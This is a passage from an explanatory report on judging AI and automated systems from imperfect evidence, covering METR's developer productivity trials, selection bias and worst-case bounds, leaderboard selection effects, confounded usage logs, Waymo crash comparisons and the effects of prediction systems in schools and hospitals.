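In August 2025, METR began a new study with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects, and METR again randomized whether AI was allowed on each task. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

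| Study and group | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes that AI did speed developers up more by early 2026, but it considers these data only very weak evidence of how much. The estimate changed by 37 points in under a year between the first two rows, but the +19% covers all 16 original developers, while the −18% covers only the ten who agreed to come back. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the new study alone doesn't rule out that the tools made no difference.

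METR's main concern was that certain developers and tasks were missing from the sample. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

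Becker and colleagues had already warned in their 2025 paper that heavy users of AI might avoid a study in which they couldn't use it on half their tasks. No one gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that this restriction would probably keep them out of any future round.

### Before and after the coin toss

Developers who refuse to join or hold back tasks do so before randomization, so the comparison remains valid but applies to a narrower population. The trial estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S=1], the effect on the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

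Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on tasks that a developer submits and 50% on those she withholds, and the withheld tasks make up a fifth of her working hours. AI then saves 14% of her time overall, but a perfectly run trial would measure 5%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks but 9 percentage points too low for a manager who wants to know what a license would be worth across all the developer's work.

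Unequal completion after assignment is a different problem. Some developers in the late-2025 study were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This can make the comparison wrong even for the submitted tasks.

Suppose METR assigns developers 100 tasks to do with AI and 100 to do without it. In both groups, half the tasks would take one hour without AI and half would take five, and AI cuts the time for every task by 20%. With AI, developers finish all 100 tasks, taking 2.4 hours on average. Without AI, they finish all 50 short tasks but abandon 30 of the 50 long ones, so their finished tasks take 2.14 hours on average. AI therefore appears to increase the time per task by 12%, even though it reduces the time for every task.

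METR's analysis is partly protected against this. In the early trial, Becker and colleagues adjusted for how long each developer had expected the task to take without AI, which would correct the example above if the forecasts were accurate. But people often give up on a task because it turns out harder than they expected, and a forecast made beforehand can't correct for that. This was less of a problem in the early trial. Developers accidentally left 7 tasks unfinished without AI and 6 with it, and the slowdown was still 21% among developers who had left none. They also dropped 24 tasks deliberately, but Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that the lack of AI was the reason.

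METR ranked unequal completion among the less severe problems of the late-2025 study, and it may be right about the size of the problem. But unequal completion means the two groups of tasks are no longer alike, and narrowing the claim doesn't fix the comparison. Narrowing does help with withheld tasks, because a reader can limit the claim to the tasks that were submitted.

### Is the estimate a lower bound?

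METR calls its late-2025 estimate a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This depends on developers having withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The early trial gives some reason to doubt that they did, because the developers there were wrong about whether AI helped them on average, though they might still be able to tell which tasks it helps with more.

A reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), gives this some support. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole public dataset, 12% for tasks on which developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. However, TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so the real gap may be smaller.

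TFD also tried to adjust for the missing cases. It assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD acknowledges that this figure is deliberately generous. METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers had withheld some tasks, but those tasks could be a much smaller share of the work, and METR thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks.

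A manager who only wants to know whether AI coding tools save any time could rely on a lower bound if it were clearly above zero. METR's results don't provide such a bound. METR expects its point estimates to be too low, but their confidence intervals still allow for a slowdown.

### What METR tried next

METR listed several possible redesigns. It could pay more and run shorter, more intense experiments so that fewer people refuse. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but lose much of the realism that set the original trial apart. Or it could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each works entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the selective choice of tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the selection of developers, because those unwilling to work without AI would have to refuse the whole study. It would also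 make the estimate less precise.

METR's other estimates from 2026 don't use randomization. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members who had used Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and comparing these estimates with the time actually spent gave savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times. The sample contains only work for which people chose to use the agent, so the study treats its result as a soft upper bound. The trial has the opposite gap, because it lacks work that people refused to do without an agent. Combining this upper bound with the trial's likely lower bound into a single range would be a mistake, because the people and the tasks were different.

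METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much more *value* they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. METR's *Featured Research* reports a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times as much, but says there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with it. None of this work replaces the comparison that the trial was meant to provide.

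### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't know how the missing cases would have turned out can still calculate how much they could matter. The economist Charles Manski is closely associated with this approach, which also produced the wide range for the router log earlier. It starts from the identity

E[Y] = P(S=1) × E[Y | S=1] + P(S=0) × E[Y | S=0].

The data give every term except the last. If Y is success or failure, that term must lie between 0 and 1, so setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible averages.

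Suppose a company tests a coding agent on its backlog but can grade only the 70% of tasks that have automatic checks. The agent succeeds on 80% of those. Its success rate on the whole backlog could be anywhere from 56% (0.7 × 0.8), if it would fail every ungraded task, to 86% (56% + 30%), if it would succeed on all of them. The width of this range always equals the share of cases screened out.

Whether such a range is too wide depends on the decision. If the agent is worth deploying at any success rate above 50%, the company can go ahead without learning more about the ungraded tasks. If the bar is 75%, the range doesn't settle the decision. The agent reaches 75% only if it succeeds on at least 63% of the ungraded tasks. The company could assume that these are no easier than the graded ones, but that only lowers the top of the range from 86% to 80%, which is still above the bar. It would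 do better to draw 50 of the ungraded tasks at random and have engineers grade the results by hand. If 20 succeed, the estimated overall success rate is 68%, with a sampling margin of error of about four points, and the agent falls short of the bar.

These bounds assume the 80% is exact. With only a few graded tasks, the company would have to widen the range further to allow for chance.

When the two groups in a trial complete different shares of their tasks, the uncertainty about unfinished tasks in each group adds up. Suppose people finish 95% of their tasks with AI and 70% without it, and both groups succeed on 80% of the tasks they finish. Depending on how the unfinished tasks would have turned out, the success rate over all assigned tasks is between 76% and 81% with AI, and between 56% and 86% without it. AI could therefore have lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points or raised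 it by 25, even though the two groups had the same success rate on finished tasks.

Task times are harder to bound because a task can take arbitrarily long. Becker and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem with 27 tasks whose code nobody had reviewed by the end of the early trial. Changes after review averaged 15 minutes when developers could use AI and 9 minutes when they couldn't. The researchers recalculated the result as if the unreviewed tasks needed a full hour of changes in one condition and none in the other, and then the reverse. Even with such lopsided assumptions, the slowdown remained, at 14% and 23%, though an hour isn't a strict maximum. The same exercise would be much less informative for the late-2025 study, where a single withheld task might have taken 20 hours without AI.

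### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gives visitors two anonymous answers to a prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that relates the difference between two models' scores to how often one beats the other. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that companies could test several unreleased variants privately and make only one score public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google. In the abstract of the version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they report that one provider tested 27 variants before making one public in second place.

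A variant's measured score is its true score plus an error that comes from the limited number of votes. The standard error is the typical size of this error. For a single variant, positive and negative errors are equally likely and average to zero. But if a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the top score, it is publishing the score with the highest error. About one score in 44 is more than two standard errors above the true score. Among 27 independent scores, there is a 46% probability that at least one is, and the highest is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. This average overestimate rises slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for the better of two to 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.25 for the best of 50.

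Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both scores and publishes only 1,069 is taking advantage of that noise.

Arena had a better objection to the size of the claimed effect. In the paper's original simulation, private testing added about 100 points to a score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note written in Arena's defense, points out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the size of the effect. A revised version of the paper describes simulated votes and reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although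 a summary box still reports 100 points from ten. Arena's simulation of identical variants found an advantage of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 10 points too high. With fewer votes, the advantage would be larger. The intervals around the two identical copies extended about 21 points on either side. If they are 95% intervals, the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high.

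Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

The technical note also points out that real variants usually aren't equally good, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the variants' true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real and half is luck. A buyer gets the real half because the company releases the winning variant, so only the half due to luck makes the published score misleading.

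Arena initially stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this ignored the paper's point. Publishing only that score doesn't prevent selection if the company uses the scores to choose which variant to release.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company gains nothing from lucky errors in private testing if the public score uses only votes collected after release, because the winning variant's luck doesn't carry over. Arena has moved partway toward this. Its policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, treats a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. Companies may still test multiple variants and see the results privately, so Arena has not adopted the first paper's proposals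 to publish every score and to limit each company to about three variants at a time.

The policy doesn't specify whether votes from private testing stay in the final score. If Arena pooled 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 new ones, a 10-point advantage would shrink to 6 points, whereas discarding the private votes would remove the advantage.

Collecting fresh votes also doesn't prevent a company from *publicly* releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 2026 and found that some models could climb seven or more places with a single clone. They propose that companies rank their own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its company ranked above it. A company with two identical models would then have to rank one first before seeing which scored higher by chance.

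How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the leaderboard. At the time of the study by Hays and colleagues, the top model won only 58% of its contests against the model in 20th place. That is a gap of about 56 points on the Elo scale that Arena uses, or roughly 3 points per place, so a 10-point error can move a model up three places. But the same error would change a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 51.4%. A buyer who needs a model in the top tier can ignore such an error, while one who pays extra for first place over fourth may be paying for a difference that is due to chance.

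## Can usage logs and operating records show which system is better or safer?

A buyer who doesn't trust leaderboards may prefer records of real work, such as a company's log of which assistant each employee used and how each job turned out. These records cover the tasks the buyer cares about and may number in the millions. But employees often choose the assistant themselves, so comparing two assistants also means comparing the people who chose them and the jobs they chose them for.

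The router log allowed a correction because it recorded how hard each query was. When people choose the system themselves, the log rarely records why. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives two examples in which the reason for the choice may also affect the result. A reader who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously. In coding, the difficulty of a project may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the code works.

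### Combining a log with a small experiment

To the model A and the outcome Y, here a score between 0 and 1, Jin and Syrgkanis add three variables:

- X is the context, meaning the prompt and anything else the model receives.
- U is the user's hidden state, such as taste or expertise, which the log doesn't contain.
- M is the output that the model produces.

In the causal graph, U confounds the relationship between A and Y because it influences both. The model affects the outcome only through its output. U does not directly influence that output, because the model responds to the same prompt with the same kind of text no matter who typed the prompt.

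A company can compare models by combining three sources of data. The usage log is large, but users chose which model to use. A randomized experiment assigns models by chance, but it is usually small because overriding users' choices disrupts their work. In a replay, the company runs each model on stored prompts and saves the outputs. Replay is inexpensive, but the outputs have no ratings because no user sees them.

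Suppose a news site offers two models that summarize articles. Half its readers are busy and half are thorough, and the table gives the share who are satisfied with each kind of summary.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Busy readers | 80% | 30% |
| Thorough readers | 60% | 90% |
| All readers | 70% | 60% |

Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time, and model B does so 30% of the time. If every busy reader chooses A and every thorough reader chooses B, the log shows 70% satisfaction with A and 81% with B. But A would satisfy more readers if the site gave everyone the same model. Across all readers, short summaries satisfy 70% and long ones satisfy 60%, so A would satisfy 68% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60%) and B would satisfy 63% (0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 60%).

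Replay alone doesn't fix this, because it shows how often each model writes short summaries, but someone still has to score them. In the log, most readers of short summaries are busy and most readers of long ones are thorough, so satisfaction is 75% for short summaries and 77% for long ones. Scoring the replayed summaries with these rates still puts B slightly ahead. In the experiment, busy and thorough readers are equally likely to get a short summary, and satisfaction is 70% for short summaries and 60% for long ones. Combining these rates with the replayed frequencies gives the correct results, 68% for A and 63% for B.

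Jin and Syrgkanis prove this in general. Let r*(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is x and the output is m. The value of model a in context x is then

q(x, a) = E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[r*(x, M)],

where M on the right is a replayed output of model a in context x. Averaging q over all contexts gives μ(a), the model's overall value. A company choosing one model for everyone needs μ(a), and one that picks a model for each prompt needs q(x, a).

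The theorem depends on five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay produces the same distribution of outputs as live use, and the experiment covers every kind of output that replay produces.
3. The same user with the same prompt and output would give the same score in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
4. Given the prompt and the model, the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output.
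5. The experiment's prompts come from the same population as the prompts the decision concerns.

Under assumptions 1 and 4, the people who read any given output in the experiment are representative of users. Assumption 3 lets the analyst apply their average score to the case where everyone gets model a. Assumption 2 gives the right mix of outputs, and assumption 5 gives the right mix of prompts. Jin and Syrgkanis don't use the log in the proof, only afterwards to make the estimates less noisy.

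Because the experiment assigns models at random, each model's average score already estimates μ(a) without replay. Replay makes the estimates more precise, because a reader's rating of a short summary from model A also helps to estimate how readers would rate a short summary from model B. In the news example, replay roughly halves the standard error of the difference between the models, so the site could reach the same precision with about a quarter of the readers.

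### What the log contributes

Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much a log helps, using 48 news articles and summaries of them by 20 models. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four types of simulated reader weighted these qualities differently. The researchers drew artificial logs and experiments from this pool and compared six methods of recommending a model for each article. They measured "regret", the average score lost by recommending a model other than the best one. The table shows three of the methods. The pooled method fits one prediction model to both the log and the experiment, and uses the experiment to set the log's weight.

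| Method | 2,000 log records, 20 randomized | 2,000 log records, 200 randomized | 20,000 log records, 20 randomized | 20,000 log records, 200 randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The log helps noticeably when there are only 20 randomized records, but with 200 the experiment does slightly better without it. Most of these differences are too small to rely on. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, yet its regret with 20 randomized records was 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in another, which must be due to chance or some other difference between the runs.

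A confounded log can still do well because confounding distorts the scores but doesn't always change which model ranks first. How often the top model changes depends on how strong the confounding is. The researchers set that strength themselves here, so a company can't use their results to judge how misleading its own log is. Jin and Syrgkanis also acknowledge that these benchmarks don't test the theorem directly.

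The ranking of methods also depended on what they had to estimate. When only a nearly perfect summary satisfied the simulated readers, the experiment-only method had an average regret of 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the pooled method. Another method used the log only to select which features of a summary to consider, and took all its scores from the experiment. It was the worst of the six at choosing a model for each article, but in a separate comparison of four methods it was the most accurate at estimating each model's overall value.

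On the coding benchmark, which used real software issues and patches that AI agents had written for them, that method was also among the best when the score mostly reflected a patch's size and focus. Methods that also used the log's outcomes did better once the weight on whether the patch fixed the problem rose above about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The features the first method had learned explained 35% of the variation in scores when that weight was 0, but only 8% when it was 1. A company can't know which method suits its log until it has decided what it values. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized test.

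### Why the method fails for conversations

The theorem covers one prompt and one answer. Suppose an accountant and a novice ask the same model the same question about a tax form, and the model makes a mistake. The accountant points it out and gets a corrected answer, while the novice accepts the wrong one. The users' expertise changed the final output, so assumption 4 fails. The people who received good final answers in the experiment are then disproportionately accountants, so their scores no longer represent everyone's.

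Replaying logged conversations with another model also fails to show which system is better or safer, because the user's stored second message responds to what the original model wrote. The other model would have written something else, and the user would have replied differently.

When assumption 4 fails, as it does in long sessions with coding agents, a company can still assign whole conversations to models at random and compare the average outcomes, because that comparison doesn't rely on the assumption. The experiment has to be larger, though, because it lacks the extra precision from replay.

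### Volunteers and a coin toss at Microsoft

Unlike Jin and Syrgkanis, who had to construct their logs, Young and Dillon (2026) used real ones in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. In December 2022, their employer, Microsoft, switched on a new Windows feature for two weeks on a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. The feature was already available in the settings, and in a separate sample of about 445,000 devices, 4.5% of users had turned it on themselves. Young and Dillon withheld the feature's identity so that they could publish the data, but the situation is the same as when some employees adopt an AI assistant early.

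The volunteers' devices were in use for about 54 hours in two weeks, compared with 38 hours for other users' devices. Young and Dillon tried to remove such differences using records of usage, region, manufacturer and device type, and then checked the results against the experiment.

They tried five methods. One was ordinary linear regression, and another predicted each device's outcome with and without the feature. Two others used each device's estimated probability of opting in, one to match similar devices and the other to weight them. The last, a "doubly robust" method, combines predicted outcomes with weights and gives the right answer with enough data if either part is correct.

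For a general measure of device performance, the 95% confidence intervals from all five methods contained the experimental estimate. Young and Dillon got this result after dropping devices with less than a 2.6% estimated chance of opting in, about a third of the sample. Without this step, the estimates were somewhat too high, and only the doubly robust interval still contained the experimental estimate. They also tuned their prediction models and averaged 50 versions of each. With poorly fitting models, the doubly robust method did no better than a raw comparison of volunteers with everyone else. One untuned model produced an estimated effect of −55 on a measure that averages about 4.

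Dropping devices changed what was estimated, because the result no longer applies to users who would almost never turn the feature on. This matters little if a company plans to keep the feature optional, but more if it plans to require the feature for everyone.

None of the adjustments worked for the outcome that the feature was meant to change. Even the best methods estimated that the feature made the outcome 54 percentage points less likely, barely closer to the experiment's 43 than the raw comparison was. Young and Dillon suspect that a factor missing from their records influenced both who opted in and the outcome. Among volunteers, predictions of this outcome from the available records were hardly better than guesses. An analyst without an experiment might have taken that as a warning, although a common test for hidden confounding showed little sign of a problem. Another possible explanation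 for the error is that some volunteers had used the feature for months, while the experimental devices had it for only two weeks.

Whether an error of 11 points matters depends on the decision. The opt-in data gave the right direction for both outcomes, even before any adjustment. The data also correctly ranked groups of devices by the size of the feature's effect on the targeted outcome, which would help a company decide who should get a scarce feature first. But a company that needed a change of at least 50 points to justify the cost would have made the wrong choice by relying on these data.

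A method that works on one dataset may fail on another. Young and Dillon also reanalyzed a famous study of a job training program, in which an experiment had found a gain of about $1,770. When they took the comparison group from one national survey, four methods estimated gains between about $1,100 and $2,400. With a different survey, three methods estimated gains of around $1,000, but matching estimated a loss of about $1,300.

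An analyst with only the opt-in data couldn't have been sure which of the two Windows estimates to trust. Microsoft found out by randomly switching the feature on for fewer than 12,000 devices.

### Driverless cars

Nobody randomly assigns car trips to human drivers and driverless cars, so officials who decide where robotaxis may operate have to rely heavily on operating records. The largest recent comparison comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

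| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates imply about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It uses a separate safety case to assess whether its cars are ready for the road, and treats the crash data as confirmation in retrospect.

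The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data. Waymo limits it to passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, excluding freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because US regulators estimate that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks for unreported crashes, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

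The adjustment for location deserves the most scrutiny. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The estimated reduction in San Francisco is 90%, mainly because the benchmark there is so high.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where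 the sample was small.

IIHS had to screen the data heavily because, during the years it studied, companies had to report even minor crashes to the federal government, while human drivers report only about half of theirs to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation running. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736. The result for Waymo is based on 64 driverless crashes. If the researchers had judged twice as many to be reportable, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%. Counts of injury crashes and airbag deployments depend less on such judgments.

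A common objection is that the average human-driven car is older and lacks modern safety equipment, as ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data suggest that vehicle age and equipment explain only a little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the newest ones with driver assistance. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower, respectively.

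Other criticism concerns what the statistics leave out. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of combined figures can work as public relations by playing down unusual failures, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. An injury rate, for example, doesn't tell a city how often the vehicles block its streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

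A crash rate per mile also doesn't quite measure the effect of allowing robotaxis into a city, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis often drive empty between rides. If a quarter of their miles were empty and replaced nothing, the reduction in injury crashes per useful mile would be 76% instead of 82%. The effect on the city would also depend on how residents would have traveled without the service.

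None of these problems comes close to explaining the whole difference in injury crashes. For that, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high. Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, also show a similar gap. ArenaEV reports that Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan thinks Waymo has driven far enough for an accurate comparison and that consistent results across cities strengthen it. The data are a good basis for letting Waymo keep operating on the streets it already uses, but they are much weaker evidence about its safety on freeways or in a city with heavy snow.

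### When compliance records become a ranking

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Cruise and Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, had not published their driverless mileage. It counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but it would be a mistake to conclude from these counts that Zoox was five times as safe. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make this kind of mistake, treating records that companies keep for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator as if they had been collected to compare systems.

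In California's "disengagement" reports, companies listed the occasions when a test vehicle left autonomous mode. A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, will report more disengagements than a careless rival. The state says the reports record each company's activity and don't compare companies.

The same records can be good for detecting failures but unfit for ranking systems. One report that a car drove past a stopped school bus can justify an investigation, regardless of how many miles were driven. Monitoring a company's incident rate is harder, but it can still work with incomplete records. Suppose two companies both have 10 incidents per million miles, but one records 90% of them and the other records 45%. The second looks twice as safe. But if its true rate doubles while it still records 45% of incidents, its recorded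 rate also doubles, from 4.5 to 9 per million miles, so its engineers will notice the change.

Even this kind of monitoring becomes unreliable if the reporting rules change. The federal government raised its threshold for reporting property damage in 2025, so the number of crashes a company reported could have fallen that year without its cars becoming any safer.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", a statement of what must be true for operating data to support a particular comparison. They start from the claim and work back to the data it requires. The table lists the five mismatches a contract should address and shows how they apply to Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

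| Possible mismatch | What the contract specifies | Waymo's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The capability, and why the measured outcome represents it | Injuries and airbag deployments represent safety; blocked traffic doesn't count |
| Exposure | The opportunities for the event to occur | Miles without a human driver |
| Domain | The conditions that the claim covers | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas |
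| Capture | How events get into the data | Mandatory company reports for Waymo, police reports for people |
| Governance | Who controls the data and chooses the comparison | Waymo does both, but publishes report numbers that outsiders can check |

The last row presents a dilemma because the company that operates a system usually has both the best data about it and the strongest interest in a favorable result. Lin and colleagues don't want to exclude operators, since nobody could calculate a rate without Waymo's mileage. They recommend open methods, outside audits and independent replication, as in the IIHS study.

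Some comparisons don't need mileage because they use only crash records. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated and human-driven vehicles. This can show where a system is relatively weak, but not whether it is safer. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions make up about 48% of injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark. Yet Waymo's *rate* of these crashes is 48% lower than the benchmark's. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates of other types, such as collisions at intersections, are lower by a much wider margin.

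The evaluation contract is a proposal, and Lin and colleagues present no data on whether it improves decisions. They also give too little attention to who chooses the system. Microsoft's opt-in data had the same outcome measures, the same two weeks and very similar devices as the experiment. The data would have satisfied most of the contract, but the estimate was still 11 points off. A contract for an AI assistant should also record how each user came to have that assistant and what the analyst assumes about those who chose it.

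Lin and colleagues add that developers should decide what to record before deployment, because they may be unable to reconstruct missing data later. A hospital that wants to compare two assistants next year needs to record from the start which staff had access to each one and how many cases they handled, including cases in which they used neither. If the hospital also randomly assigns which assistant opens for a small share of cases, it can check its log against the results of that experiment.

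## Will a system that predicts well improve outcomes once deployed?

Even perfect records of a hospital alert may show only that it predicts well. A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it, the action works, and nobody would have taken that action anyway. Suppose 1,000 patients a year develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alert flags 800 of them in time. Doctors already suspect sepsis in 500 of those 800. They act on the alert for 180 of the other 300, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those 180, or nine people. A more accurate alert that flags 900 patients would still save only nine if doctors already suspected sepsis in the extra 100. Either alert could do more harm than good if false alarms keep staff away from other patients.

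Kleinberg and colleagues could rely on existing medical knowledge about the benefit of a hip replacement, but people who deploy an alert rarely know in advance how staff will respond to it.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched a system that estimates each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It uses more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, and labels students as low, moderate or high risk. School counselors mainly use the labels to decide which new ninth graders need attention first.

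*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The system's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.80, which means a randomly chosen student who graduated had an 80% chance of having a better score than a randomly chosen student who didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

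The scores underestimated almost all students' chances of graduating, but they ranked students in roughly the right order. The ranking was less fair between racial groups. An 80% graduation rate corresponded to a score of around 0.35 for White students and closer to 0.6 for non-White students. A school that helped students with the lowest scores first would therefore reach White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

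None of this shows whether the labels helped anyone. Comparing graduation rates between labels would make the high-risk label look harmful, because the system gives it to students who were already likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The department adds a small margin to each score and labels the student high risk if the result is below 0.785. A student at 0.784 is almost identical to one at 0.786, but only the first gets the high-risk label and priority for help. If the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, the label probably caused it, provided nothing else changes there.

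The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Both estimates cover only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

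A sample of 215,000 students was plenty for measuring accuracy, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to help estimate the effect of being labeled high-risk. The result is inconclusive rather than negative, because the interval includes both no gain and a gain of ten points. Even a five-point gain would be about as large as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

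The estimand is also narrower than the effect of having the system because it covers only students near the cutoff, and those at much higher risk may respond differently. If counselors have a fixed number of hours, they may help students just below the cutoff partly by giving less time to those just above it. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would then overstate the benefit to the school as a whole.

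Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of students ranked most at risk by the first model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second model. The first model is more accurate, but if help raises each of these students' chance of graduating by five percentage points, helping either group leads to the same number of extra graduates.

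That conclusion assumes that help works equally well for both groups. The researchers found no clear differences in effect between the subgroups they checked, but their estimates were too noisy to rule them out. The students on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they might need less help to graduate. But this list gives low priority to struggling students in good schools.

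### Two sepsis alerts

Two older sepsis alerts have had very different reputations. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarizes a 2021 validation on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside validations found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

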